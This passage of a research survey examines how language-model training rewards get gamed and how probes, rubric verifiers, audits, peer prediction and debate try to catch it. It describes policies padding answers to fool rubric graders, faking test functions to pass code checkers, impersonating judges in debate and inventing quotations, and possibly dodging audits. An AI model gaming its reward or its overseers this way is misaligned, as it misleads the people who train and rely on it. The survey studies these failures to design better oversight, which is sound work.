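The most direct approach is to look inside the model. A linear probe does this with a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a 2024 study of "quirky" language models, in which probes recovered the correct answer from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, other researchers needed no labelled examples to find directions in the activations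 that track truth. These results suggest that models often carry information that their answers don't express.

Developers have to train or test a probe on questions that people can answer. If the model's activations represent both what is true and what people believe, the probe could track either, and developers couldn't tell which because the two match on those questions. A linear probe is at least too simple to work out people's beliefs, so it can track them only if the model already represents them.

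Jia and colleagues used the model's internals to measure whether an answer depends on the stated reasoning. Let $g_t$ be how strongly the model's loss on its answer responds to a small change in the internal representation of token $t$. The share of this sensitivity that falls on the prompt is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} g_t}{\sum_{t \in \text{prompt, reasoning, answer}} g_t}.$$

A high share suggests that the answer bypasses the reasoning. To test the measure, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%, and the measure ranked them correctly. A different measure, based on how much the model's answer probabilities shifted when it no longer had access to its reasoning, ranked them in reverse. Measures of a model's internals therefore need checking against its behaviour,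 and that check is subject to the limits of the hint test.

Using a probe's reading as a reward creates a further problem, because training changes the activations as well as the words. A policy could become more honest, or it could keep giving the same false answers while representing the truth in a form the probe doesn't detect. The *ELK prize results* describe how far this could go in theory. Several entrants proposed identifying a human simulator by how similar its computations are to those of a model that predicts people's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that any reporter has a more complicated, scrambled version whose computations would be hard to reuse for anything else. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler than an honest reporter, and training might produce it instead.

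This argument shows that such a reporter could exist, not that training would find one. A developer can lower the risk by keeping the probe out of the reward and using it only to examine the finished model. Jia and colleagues did this with their measures, so training did not reward their policies for better scores. But their training method acts on the path from prompt to answer that the measures track, so a better score after that training is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinarily trained model.

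## Does the distinction predict which rubric criteria are gamed?

The experiments on calibration, faithfulness and honesty used different models, tasks and graders, so it is hard to compare the properties themselves. Rubrics allow a fairer comparison because one verifier judges many kinds of criteria in the same answer, and a single reward trains the policy on all of them.

Each criterion $k$ in a rubric has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something a good answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verifier, usually a language model, sets $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. The reward lies between 0 and 1:

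$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics shorten a cold, and the rubric has five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Direct answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not shorten a cold | 5 | yes | no |
| Lists at least three ways to relieve symptoms | 3 | no | yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse | 2 | no | yes |
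| Uses plain language | 2 | yes | yes |
| Makes a false medical claim | −3 | no | no |

The direct answer earns $(5+2+3)/15 = 0.67$. The evasive answer earns $(3+2+2+3)/15$, which is also 0.67, although it never answers the question.

### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on rubrics for 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also judged the answers, but its judgments were not used as rewards. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

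The team tested each policy every 25 steps. Let $N_k = 1$ if the verifier accepts a criterion that it rejected at the previous test, and $J_k = 1$ if all three panel members reject it. Summed over the criteria of all test prompts, the exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

The rate is the share of newly earned credit that the panel unanimously considers undeserved. With the weak verifier, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the medical rubrics with the weak verifier.

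Part of the rise may come from genuine improvement running out, since random changes in the verifier's verdicts then make up more of the new credit. But the policy trained with the weak verifier also got worse on HealthBench, losing a quarter of its improvement after step 200, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its own.

The panel may also have been wrong to deny some of the credit. On about 3,200 medical verdicts that experts had labelled, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did.

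### What kinds of mistake the verifiers made

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 undeserved credits in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer left unstated.
- In 29.4%, the match was too loose, for example because the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim.

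The weak verifier gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

These are mistakes in reading. The verifier had the answer and the criterion, and the answer's text was usually enough to tell whether the criterion was met. A language model can therefore misjudge even what is plainly in the text. This counts against the hypothesis, which predicts that verifiers err mainly when they lack something outside the answer that the criterion depends on.

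However, the study could hardly have found any other kind of mistake. The panel received the same prompt, answer and rubric as the verifier, so a false medical claim that none of the models recognized would not have counted as a mistake. GPT-5.4 also had instructions to name the structural requirement the verifier had failed to enforce, without mentioning the medical content, so it had little opportunity to attribute a mistake to the verifier not knowing a fact.

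### Better rubric scores and worse answers

A more accurate verifier did not ensure better answers. On 500 medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the policy trained using the strong verifier. A panel of models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but the same models preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

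The judges without the rubric rated completeness 1.07 points higher after training, on a scale from 1 to 7, but factual correctness 0.85 points lower, relevance 1.10 lower and conciseness 2.91 lower. They had no answer key, so their ratings of correctness may be unreliable, and they were instructed to penalize padding. But the average answer did grow from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which can be checked without medical knowledge.

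Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly required things to be present. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share of them that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria that required something to be absent, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6% of the weight, and the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might be padded, irrelevant or subtly wrong.

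### Sorting the criteria by kind of property

The same data can be sorted into surface-defined and relational properties. Mahmoud and colleagues count the first five categories below as presence and the last two as absence. The last column is inferred from their definitions and examples.

| Category | Example of what it checks | Weight (%) | Met before and after (%) | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
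| Topic mention | discusses treatment options | 3.3 | 35.0 → 58.4 | surface-defined |
| Safety disclaimer | advises consulting a professional | 8.4 | 25.6 → 60.4 | surface-defined |
| Style | avoids jargon | 11.3 | 54.2 → 59.9 | mostly surface-defined |
| Specific assertion | states a given fact about blood volume in pregnancy | 49.4 | 21.1 → 33.7 | could be either |
| Enumeration | lists at least three symptoms | 17.9 | 28.0 → 46.1 | relational |
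| Correctness | contains no medical errors | 3.6 | 36.2 → 39.1 | relational |
| Constraint | invents no eligibility criteria | 5.0 | 59.4 → 53.0 | mostly relational |

Nearly half of the weight falls on specific assertions, which can be described as either surface-defined or relational. A grader can tell from the text alone whether an answer states a given fact. But the criterion's author presumably included that fact because it is true, so the criterion also works like a stored reference answer.

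The changes fit a division into presence and absence criteria better than one into surface-defined and relational criteria. Excluding specific assertions, the share met rose by 19 points for the surface-defined categories and by 11 for the relational ones, weighted by their importance in the reward. But the relational average combines a rise of 18 points for enumeration with little or no gain for the other two categories. Enumeration is relational, since the listed items have to be real symptoms, yet it rose like the other presence criteria. The table has no category of surface-defined prohibitions, such as a ban on answers over 200 words, so we can't tell whether they would have stagnated too.

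More importantly, these figures don't measure gaming. A policy that learns to recommend a doctor may be doing what the developer wanted. The exploitation rate would be more informative, but Mahmoud and colleagues do not break it down by category.

One result does point to access. As training changed the answers to a given prompt, the share of correctness criteria they met had almost no correlation (+0.04) with their number of incorrect claims. If the judges could reliably recognize errors, the correlation should be clearly negative. However, the counts of incorrect claims may also be unreliable, and the correlation was about as weak on HealthBench's rubrics.

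*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) uses human labels to compare judges' accuracy across kinds of criterion. On long research reports, 17 of the 18 models tested did well above chance. Those 17 averaged a balanced accuracy of 93.8% for criteria about format, 90.4% for numbers, 88.8% for facts and 87.8% for logic. All 17 judged format more accurately than facts.

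This ordering fits the distinction, but differences in the judge's access to evidence probably don't explain it. Before collecting labels, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on missing external information, so the judge could see the evidence for the remaining factual criteria. Format may be easier to check in a long report. The reports also came from finished models, and the criteria that judges find hard to apply to ordinary text are not necessarily the ones that models learn to exploit during training.

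### Changing only how the criteria are combined

The evasive answer about antibiotics could make up for its omission because the reward adds up the scores on all the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much this matters by keeping the same criteria but combining their scores differently. It trains Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and reports two scores. Coverage measures how well answers meet HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

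| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten as broader requirements | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the grouped version, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the first three criteria about antibiotics formed one group, neither example answer would earn the group's 10 points, and both would fall to a reward of 0.33. The evasive answer would no longer gain from its extra advice, but the direct answer would also get no credit for being right unless it covered the other two points.

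Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. The rewritten groups, which also name conditions that make an answer fail, recovered 10.8. So the sum accounts for part of the loss, but more than 60% of it remained under every version. The loss also varied by judge, from 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 with a judge from the same family as the training verifier.

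The paper also edits the untrained model's answers to see which changes the weighted sum rewards. In medicine, naming an item from the rubric without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. In science, where criteria often require substantive work such as a derivation, naming an item did not raise the reward.

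The closest available comparison between criteria that a policy can meet by mentioning something and criteria that require work covers four subjects. On a common set of questions about appropriateness, training with the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Scores fell most in medicine, where mentioning something earned the most reward. But they fell further in science than in dialogue, where mentioning something did earn a small reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains that the science rubrics still rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for. The science rubrics also had far fewer criteria per question than the others, and four subjects are too few to isolate the cause.

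### Vague criteria and repeated criteria

Vagueness might also make a criterion easy to game. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vagueness, where a criterion has a clear meaning but a fuzzy boundary, from ambiguity, where it has several possible meanings. "Uses clear language" is vague, because nobody can say exactly where language stops being clear.

Mahmoud and colleagues' figures give this idea little support. Style criteria are probably the vaguest in the table, and the share of them that answers met rose by only 5.7 points, while the share for safety disclaimers, which are concrete, rose by 34.9. A concrete criterion specifies exactly what the policy should add. However, the share for style criteria started much higher, and both categories ended at about 60%.

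*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes gaming to repetition instead. Criteria such as "well-organized" appear in the rubrics for many prompts, so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn the reward on all of them. This agrees with Yue and Vance's finding that policies carry over behavior they can apply as a general rule.

Their remedy removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policies on other benchmarks using the full rubrics. The table compares 8-billion-parameter policies between steps 400 and 600, when gaming was well under way. Disputed credit is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

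| Subject | Criteria dropped | Claude's score (%) | Disputed credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | about half | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | none | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | about half | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it, and the best score during training was similar in both cases. On the medical rubric, giving more weight to criteria that separated a group's answers well scored 27.0%, which was worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Nearly all of these results come from single runs.

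In science, Yang and colleagues found that dropout raised the pass rate from 41.9% to 55.9% for criteria asking for a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for criteria asking for an example. They infer that performance on demanding criteria declines first under ordinary training. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and the same dropout rate, however, the pass rate for comparisons fell by a percentage point. The pass rates also reflect Claude's judgments of which criteria the answers met, so they do not show where the training judge gave false credit.

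### Why surface features differ so much from one another

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built flaws into the reward by adding 0.5 to a judge's rubric score whenever an answer had one chosen feature, such as specific words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each feature on a medical task and an instruction-following task, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

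All four features are surface-defined, but the policy exploited them very differently. Gaming began at step 68 for blessings in the medical task and at step 478 for self-praise in the instruction-following task. It never began in two of the eight runs.

In both tasks, features took longer to spread if they accompanied successful answers less often at the start. The team measured this in the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. In the medical task, blessings had a ratio of 1.02, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.57 and didn't take hold until step 460.

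Once the policy had found a feature, how fast gaming grew depended on how hard the feature was to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the required words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the required format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly. Knowing that a property is surface-defined therefore does little to predict when a policy will exploit it or how quickly.

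The rival predictors explain different parts of the problem. A stronger verifier gives much less undeserved credit, but for the same kinds of mistake. The division of criteria into presence and absence describes which ones a policy learns to meet, and the method of combining criteria affects how much reward the policy loses by skipping an important one. None of these studies varies the verifier's access to the relatum, so they can't show what that access adds.

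### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment would train policies on the same criteria with the same verifier, but give the verifier the relatum in only some runs. If the relatum were a leaflet accompanying each medical question, for example, the policy would receive the leaflet in every run. In Chandna and colleagues' comparison, the policy and the reward model gained access together.

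The rubric would combine both kinds of property with both presence and absence.

| | Asks for something | Forbids something |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-defined | contains a bulleted list | exceeds 200 words |
| Relational | gives the dose the leaflet recommends | contradicts the leaflet |

The relational criteria must not quote the leaflet, because a criterion such as "states a dose of 500 mg" would give the verifier the leaflet's dose even in the runs meant to withhold it. A verifier without the leaflet might also reject almost everything, so the experimenters should adjust its threshold until it accepts the same share of the untrained policy's answers as the verifier with the leaflet.

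Let $F$ be the share of credited criteria that the answers do not actually meet, and $\Delta F$ its change during training. For each kind of property, the effect of access is

$$D = \Delta F_{\text{withheld}} - \Delta F_{\text{given}}.$$

The hypothesis predicts a large positive $D$ for the relational criteria and a $D$ near zero for the surface-defined ones. If only the verifier's strength matters, $D$ should be near zero for both, and false credit should grow faster with a weaker verifier. If presence matters instead, false credit should grow mainly in the table's left-hand column, with or without the leaflet. Whole answers would also need to be rated, because a policy could meet the relational criteria by copying the leaflet.

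People who have the leaflet should supply the correct labels, because a panel of models could make the same mistakes as the verifier. The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* often repeated another grader's errors. Peng and colleagues' results are more favourable to a panel, since three leading models shared only 16% of their errors on research reports. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately for each line of a checklist, measured against correct labels. The verifier should judge one criterion at a time, because every model Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate when asked for four or five verdicts at once on long records of coding work.

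The experiment needs 12 training runs to cover every combination of two levels of access, two verifiers and three random seeds. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs used 16 GPUs for about a day and a half, so 12 similar runs would take roughly 6,900 GPU-hours.

A pilot could use less compute than the full experiment by optimizing the policy's instructions instead of its weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) did this in three settings with known loopholes. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimization, and the optimized instructions often described the loophole in plain words. The full experiment would be worth running if the optimized instructions recommended inventing precise doses when the verifier could not see the leaflet, but not when it could. A negative result would be less informative,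 because some strategies that training finds may be hard to put into instructions.

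## How can a relation be rewarded when the ground truth is partly out of reach?

In the proposed experiment, the verifier has the leaflet for every answer or for none, but developers often have partial access to the truth. They may be able to check a few answers thoroughly, learn the truth later, or consult other models that have read a source the verifier can't. Random audits, delayed scoring, peer prediction and debate are ways to turn this partial access into a reward.

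### Random audits

Suppose a verifier accepts every plausible citation, and a person opens the cited page for a random share $a$ of them. A fake citation earns 1 if nobody checks it and loses $L$ if somebody does, while citing nothing earns 0. On average, a fake earns

$$(1-a) - aL = 1 - a(1+L),$$

so faking stops paying once $a > 1/(1+L)$. With $L = 9$, the developer has to audit just over 10% of citations. If the auditor recognizes only half of the fakes, the rate has to double.

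The penalty also applies to honest mistakes. With $L = 9$ and 20% audits, any wrong citation earns −1 on average. A policy whose citations are right with probability $p$ earns an average of $2p - 1$ per citation, so it does better to cite nothing when $p$ is below one half.

The calculation suggests that a developer could audit as rarely as they liked by raising $L$. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by training a small Qwen policy against a small learned reward model. Audited answers received the score of two larger reward models, minus a fine if the small reward model had overrated them by too much. The team kept the audit rate multiplied by the fine constant. Auditing 2% of answers with a fine of 50 gave a policy that judges preferred to the original model 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without audits. Auditing 20% with a fine of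 5 raised this to 71.4%. One likely reason the rarer audits helped less is that a few heavily fined answers dominated each update and made it noisy.

GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels most of the effect of a large fine. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that in a group of 16 with one fined answer, that answer's advantage can't fall below −3.75, however large the fine. As the fine grows, every other answer's advantage approaches +0.25, including those of any fakes the audit missed.

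One team trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a checker that the model could fool by supplying its own test function. An accepted program received a reward of 3.5, and a well-formed failure received 0.5. In two runs, the team audited 40% of accepted programs, one whole group at a time, and gave −11.5 to each one that had fooled the checker. By a simple calculation, cheating has the same expected reward as a well-formed failure at an audit rate of 20%, and a lower one above that. The model still kept cheating in both runs.

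Choosing where to audit worked better. An undetected cheat has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only accepted answer in its group of 16, but only 0.56 if it is one of twelve. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest accepted answers first. With a penalty of −2.5 and audits of 33% of accepted answers, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they audited the same share at random, 46% to 56% of answers were still cheats near the end of training, about as many as without audits. The result for random audits is what the simple calculation predicts, since the break-even rate for the smaller penalty is 50%. The calculation can't predict the benefit of choosing where to audit because it uses only the overall audit rate. Moya and colleagues give the more general condition that the correction from audits must outweigh the pressure toward errors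 from the ordinary reward.

A policy might learn to avoid targeted audits. When Wang and colleagues audited answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold, they found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the threshold. The difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

Audits are already part of large training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a grader that sets the reward of confirmed cheating to zero before the algorithm computes the group's statistics. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout training, though this figure excludes cases the grader missed. Every audit depends on the thorough check being right, and Li and colleagues warn that training would push a policy toward any blind spot in it.

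### Scoring forecasts after the event

We can't check today whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, but we can reward a forecast once the outcome is known. The policy states a probability $q$ that the bank will cut rates, and later receives the reward $-(q-y)^2$, where $y = 1$ if the bank did and 0 if it didn't. This reward is a proper scoring rule, and the policy usually can't change the outcome to match its forecast.

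*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with this reward. In one version, a missing or malformed forecast earned −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. An honest forecast of an event with probability $p$ earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is never below −0.25, so an honest forecaster gains nothing by refusing to answer.

Such training has produced moderate gains. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two studies improved the Brier score by 5% to 10%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that one 14-billion-parameter model matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. *FutureWorld* trained a forecaster on live events for eight consecutive days, tested each day's version on the same 500 questions,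 and found that its forecasts improved.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, just as a single answer is weak evidence of calibration. Xu et al. warn that rewarding single outcomes can teach a policy to produce reasoning that rationalizes what happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* describes another risk, that forecasts drift toward 0% or 100% after long training.

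GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which may contribute to this drift. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward | Average GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 | 0.43 |

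The honest forecast of 70% has the highest average reward, but the overconfident forecast of 80% has the highest average advantage. The three rewards differ less when the event happens than when it doesn't, and the large loss when it doesn't happen should deter overconfidence. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both cases on the same scale, so the more common case decides the result, and it favours 80%. If the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing, 70% has the highest average advantage.

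The method also requires that the policy not see the outcome before it answers. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents with the same kind of score, explicitly assumes this in its analysis. Also, many questions never resolve, or resolve too late to be useful for training.

### Peer prediction

If nobody will ever learn the truth, a developer can still compare reports with one another. Peer prediction rewards a report for its relation to other reports. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each reporter gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, restate the score. If $\bar x_k$ is the share of reporters who give answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of their predictions of that share, then giving answer $k$ earns

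$$\ln \frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}.$$

An answer therefore earns a positive score if it is more common than the reporters predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a large group answers a yes-or-no question. Everybody knows that either 80% or 40% of the group believes "no", and initially considers the two cases equally likely. A reporter who believes "no" treats that belief as evidence for the 80% case and raises its probability to two thirds. This reporter predicts that 67% will answer "no", while a reporter who believes "yes" predicts 50%. If everybody answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

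| Answer given | Score if 80% believe "no" | Score if 40% believe "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.24 | −0.34 |
| "Yes" | −0.59 | 0.34 |

A reporter who believes "no" expects an average reward of 0.05 for answering honestly and −0.28 for lying. One who believes "yes" expects 0.11 for honesty and −0.19 for lying. Honesty earns the higher expected reward because people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others predict.

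Mytsyk and colleagues used this score as a GRPO reward against sycophancy, or agreeing with the user too readily. The reporters were 64 answers from the same model to one true-or-false question, with the user's opinion included in the prompt. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But the reward made little difference to this measure in three of the four other models.

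The theory may also not explain the success. Rewarding only the predictions, which gives no direct incentive for an honest answer, reduced sycophancy almost as much. A related mechanism with a stronger guarantee for small groups did not reduce it significantly. Ordinary training on labelled examples did slightly better with about an eightieth of the compute, so the method is mainly useful where correct answers are unavailable.

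Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to free text. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer $A_t$ with and without reading another's answer $A_s$. The second participant earns

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

An answer scores well if it helps an expert model predict what others wrote. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter judge rate the answers directly worked less well.

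### Why shared errors defeat peer prediction

The scores in the yes-or-no example don't depend on which answer is true. If a common mistake leads 80% of the reporters to believe "no", they earn what they would earn if "no" were right. Judging a summary without the leaflet has the same problem, because identical reports must receive identical scores. If all 64 answers agree and predict that they will, each earns $\ln(1/1) = 0$, which gives GRPO no training signal whether the shared answer is right or wrong. If all the reporters gave the opposite of what they believe and adjusted their predictions to match, their scores would stay the same.

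Qiu and colleagues found a similar failure when they varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert was more resistant to this failure. The correlation between score and accuracy also differed by subject, at 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge.

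Models from different companies often share errors, as Yue and Vance's judges did, so using several of them doesn't guarantee independent reports. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of them, at least one model chose the right answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the probability that all the models give the same wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect.

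### Debate with verified quotations

A judge who can't read a long source may need only a few passages from it. In debate, two models that have read the source argue for different answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this on reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. The judge saw three rounds of argument but not the story. A program checked each quotation and marked it as verified only if its words matched the story. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one of the two answers, and half the time that answer was wrong. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

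| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A verified quotation confirms a small part of the relation. A debater can't invent one, and if a quotation misleads out of context, the opponent can quote the surrounding text. When Khan and colleagues sampled several arguments and kept the most persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. This result matters for rewards because training would also make the arguments more persuasive.

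Debate's advantage seems to come largely from relaying evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that in earlier studies the advantage weakened when the judge could read the passage. In their own tests on code and logic puzzles, the judge saw the whole task, and a critic could challenge the proposed solution. This improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the judge checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken.

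Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, held debates about little-known scientific topics in which the debaters had no source to quote. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still close to chance for a choice between two statements. About half of these judges began with a false belief about the topic. Among language models acting as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

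These experiments tested finished models, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate as the reward in training. A Gemini model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, and a weaker Gemini model without an answer key judged whether each solution was right. Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, as the model being trained learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%.

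The critic learned to game the judge too. In early runs, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, so the team limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. The program that checked quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates could have caught the invented ones, since the solution was available for comparison. That program would not help if both debaters cooperated to deceive the judge, a possibility that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) raises.

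### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer needs | Example of a suitable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | full access to the truth for some answers now | citations that support their claims |
| Delayed scoring | access to the truth for every answer later | forecasts of public events |
| Peer prediction | reporters with independent errors | honest answers to questions nobody can settle |
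| Debate | a capable opponent that has the source, and a way to verify quotations | answers about a document too long for the judge |

Peer prediction appears to need the least, since it requires no access to the truth. Unlike the other methods, it in theory rewards reporters for stating what they believe, which makes it relevant to honesty, where probes and confessions have their own limits. But a developer can test whether the reporters' errors are independent only on questions with known answers, and has to assume that the result also holds for questions nobody can answer.
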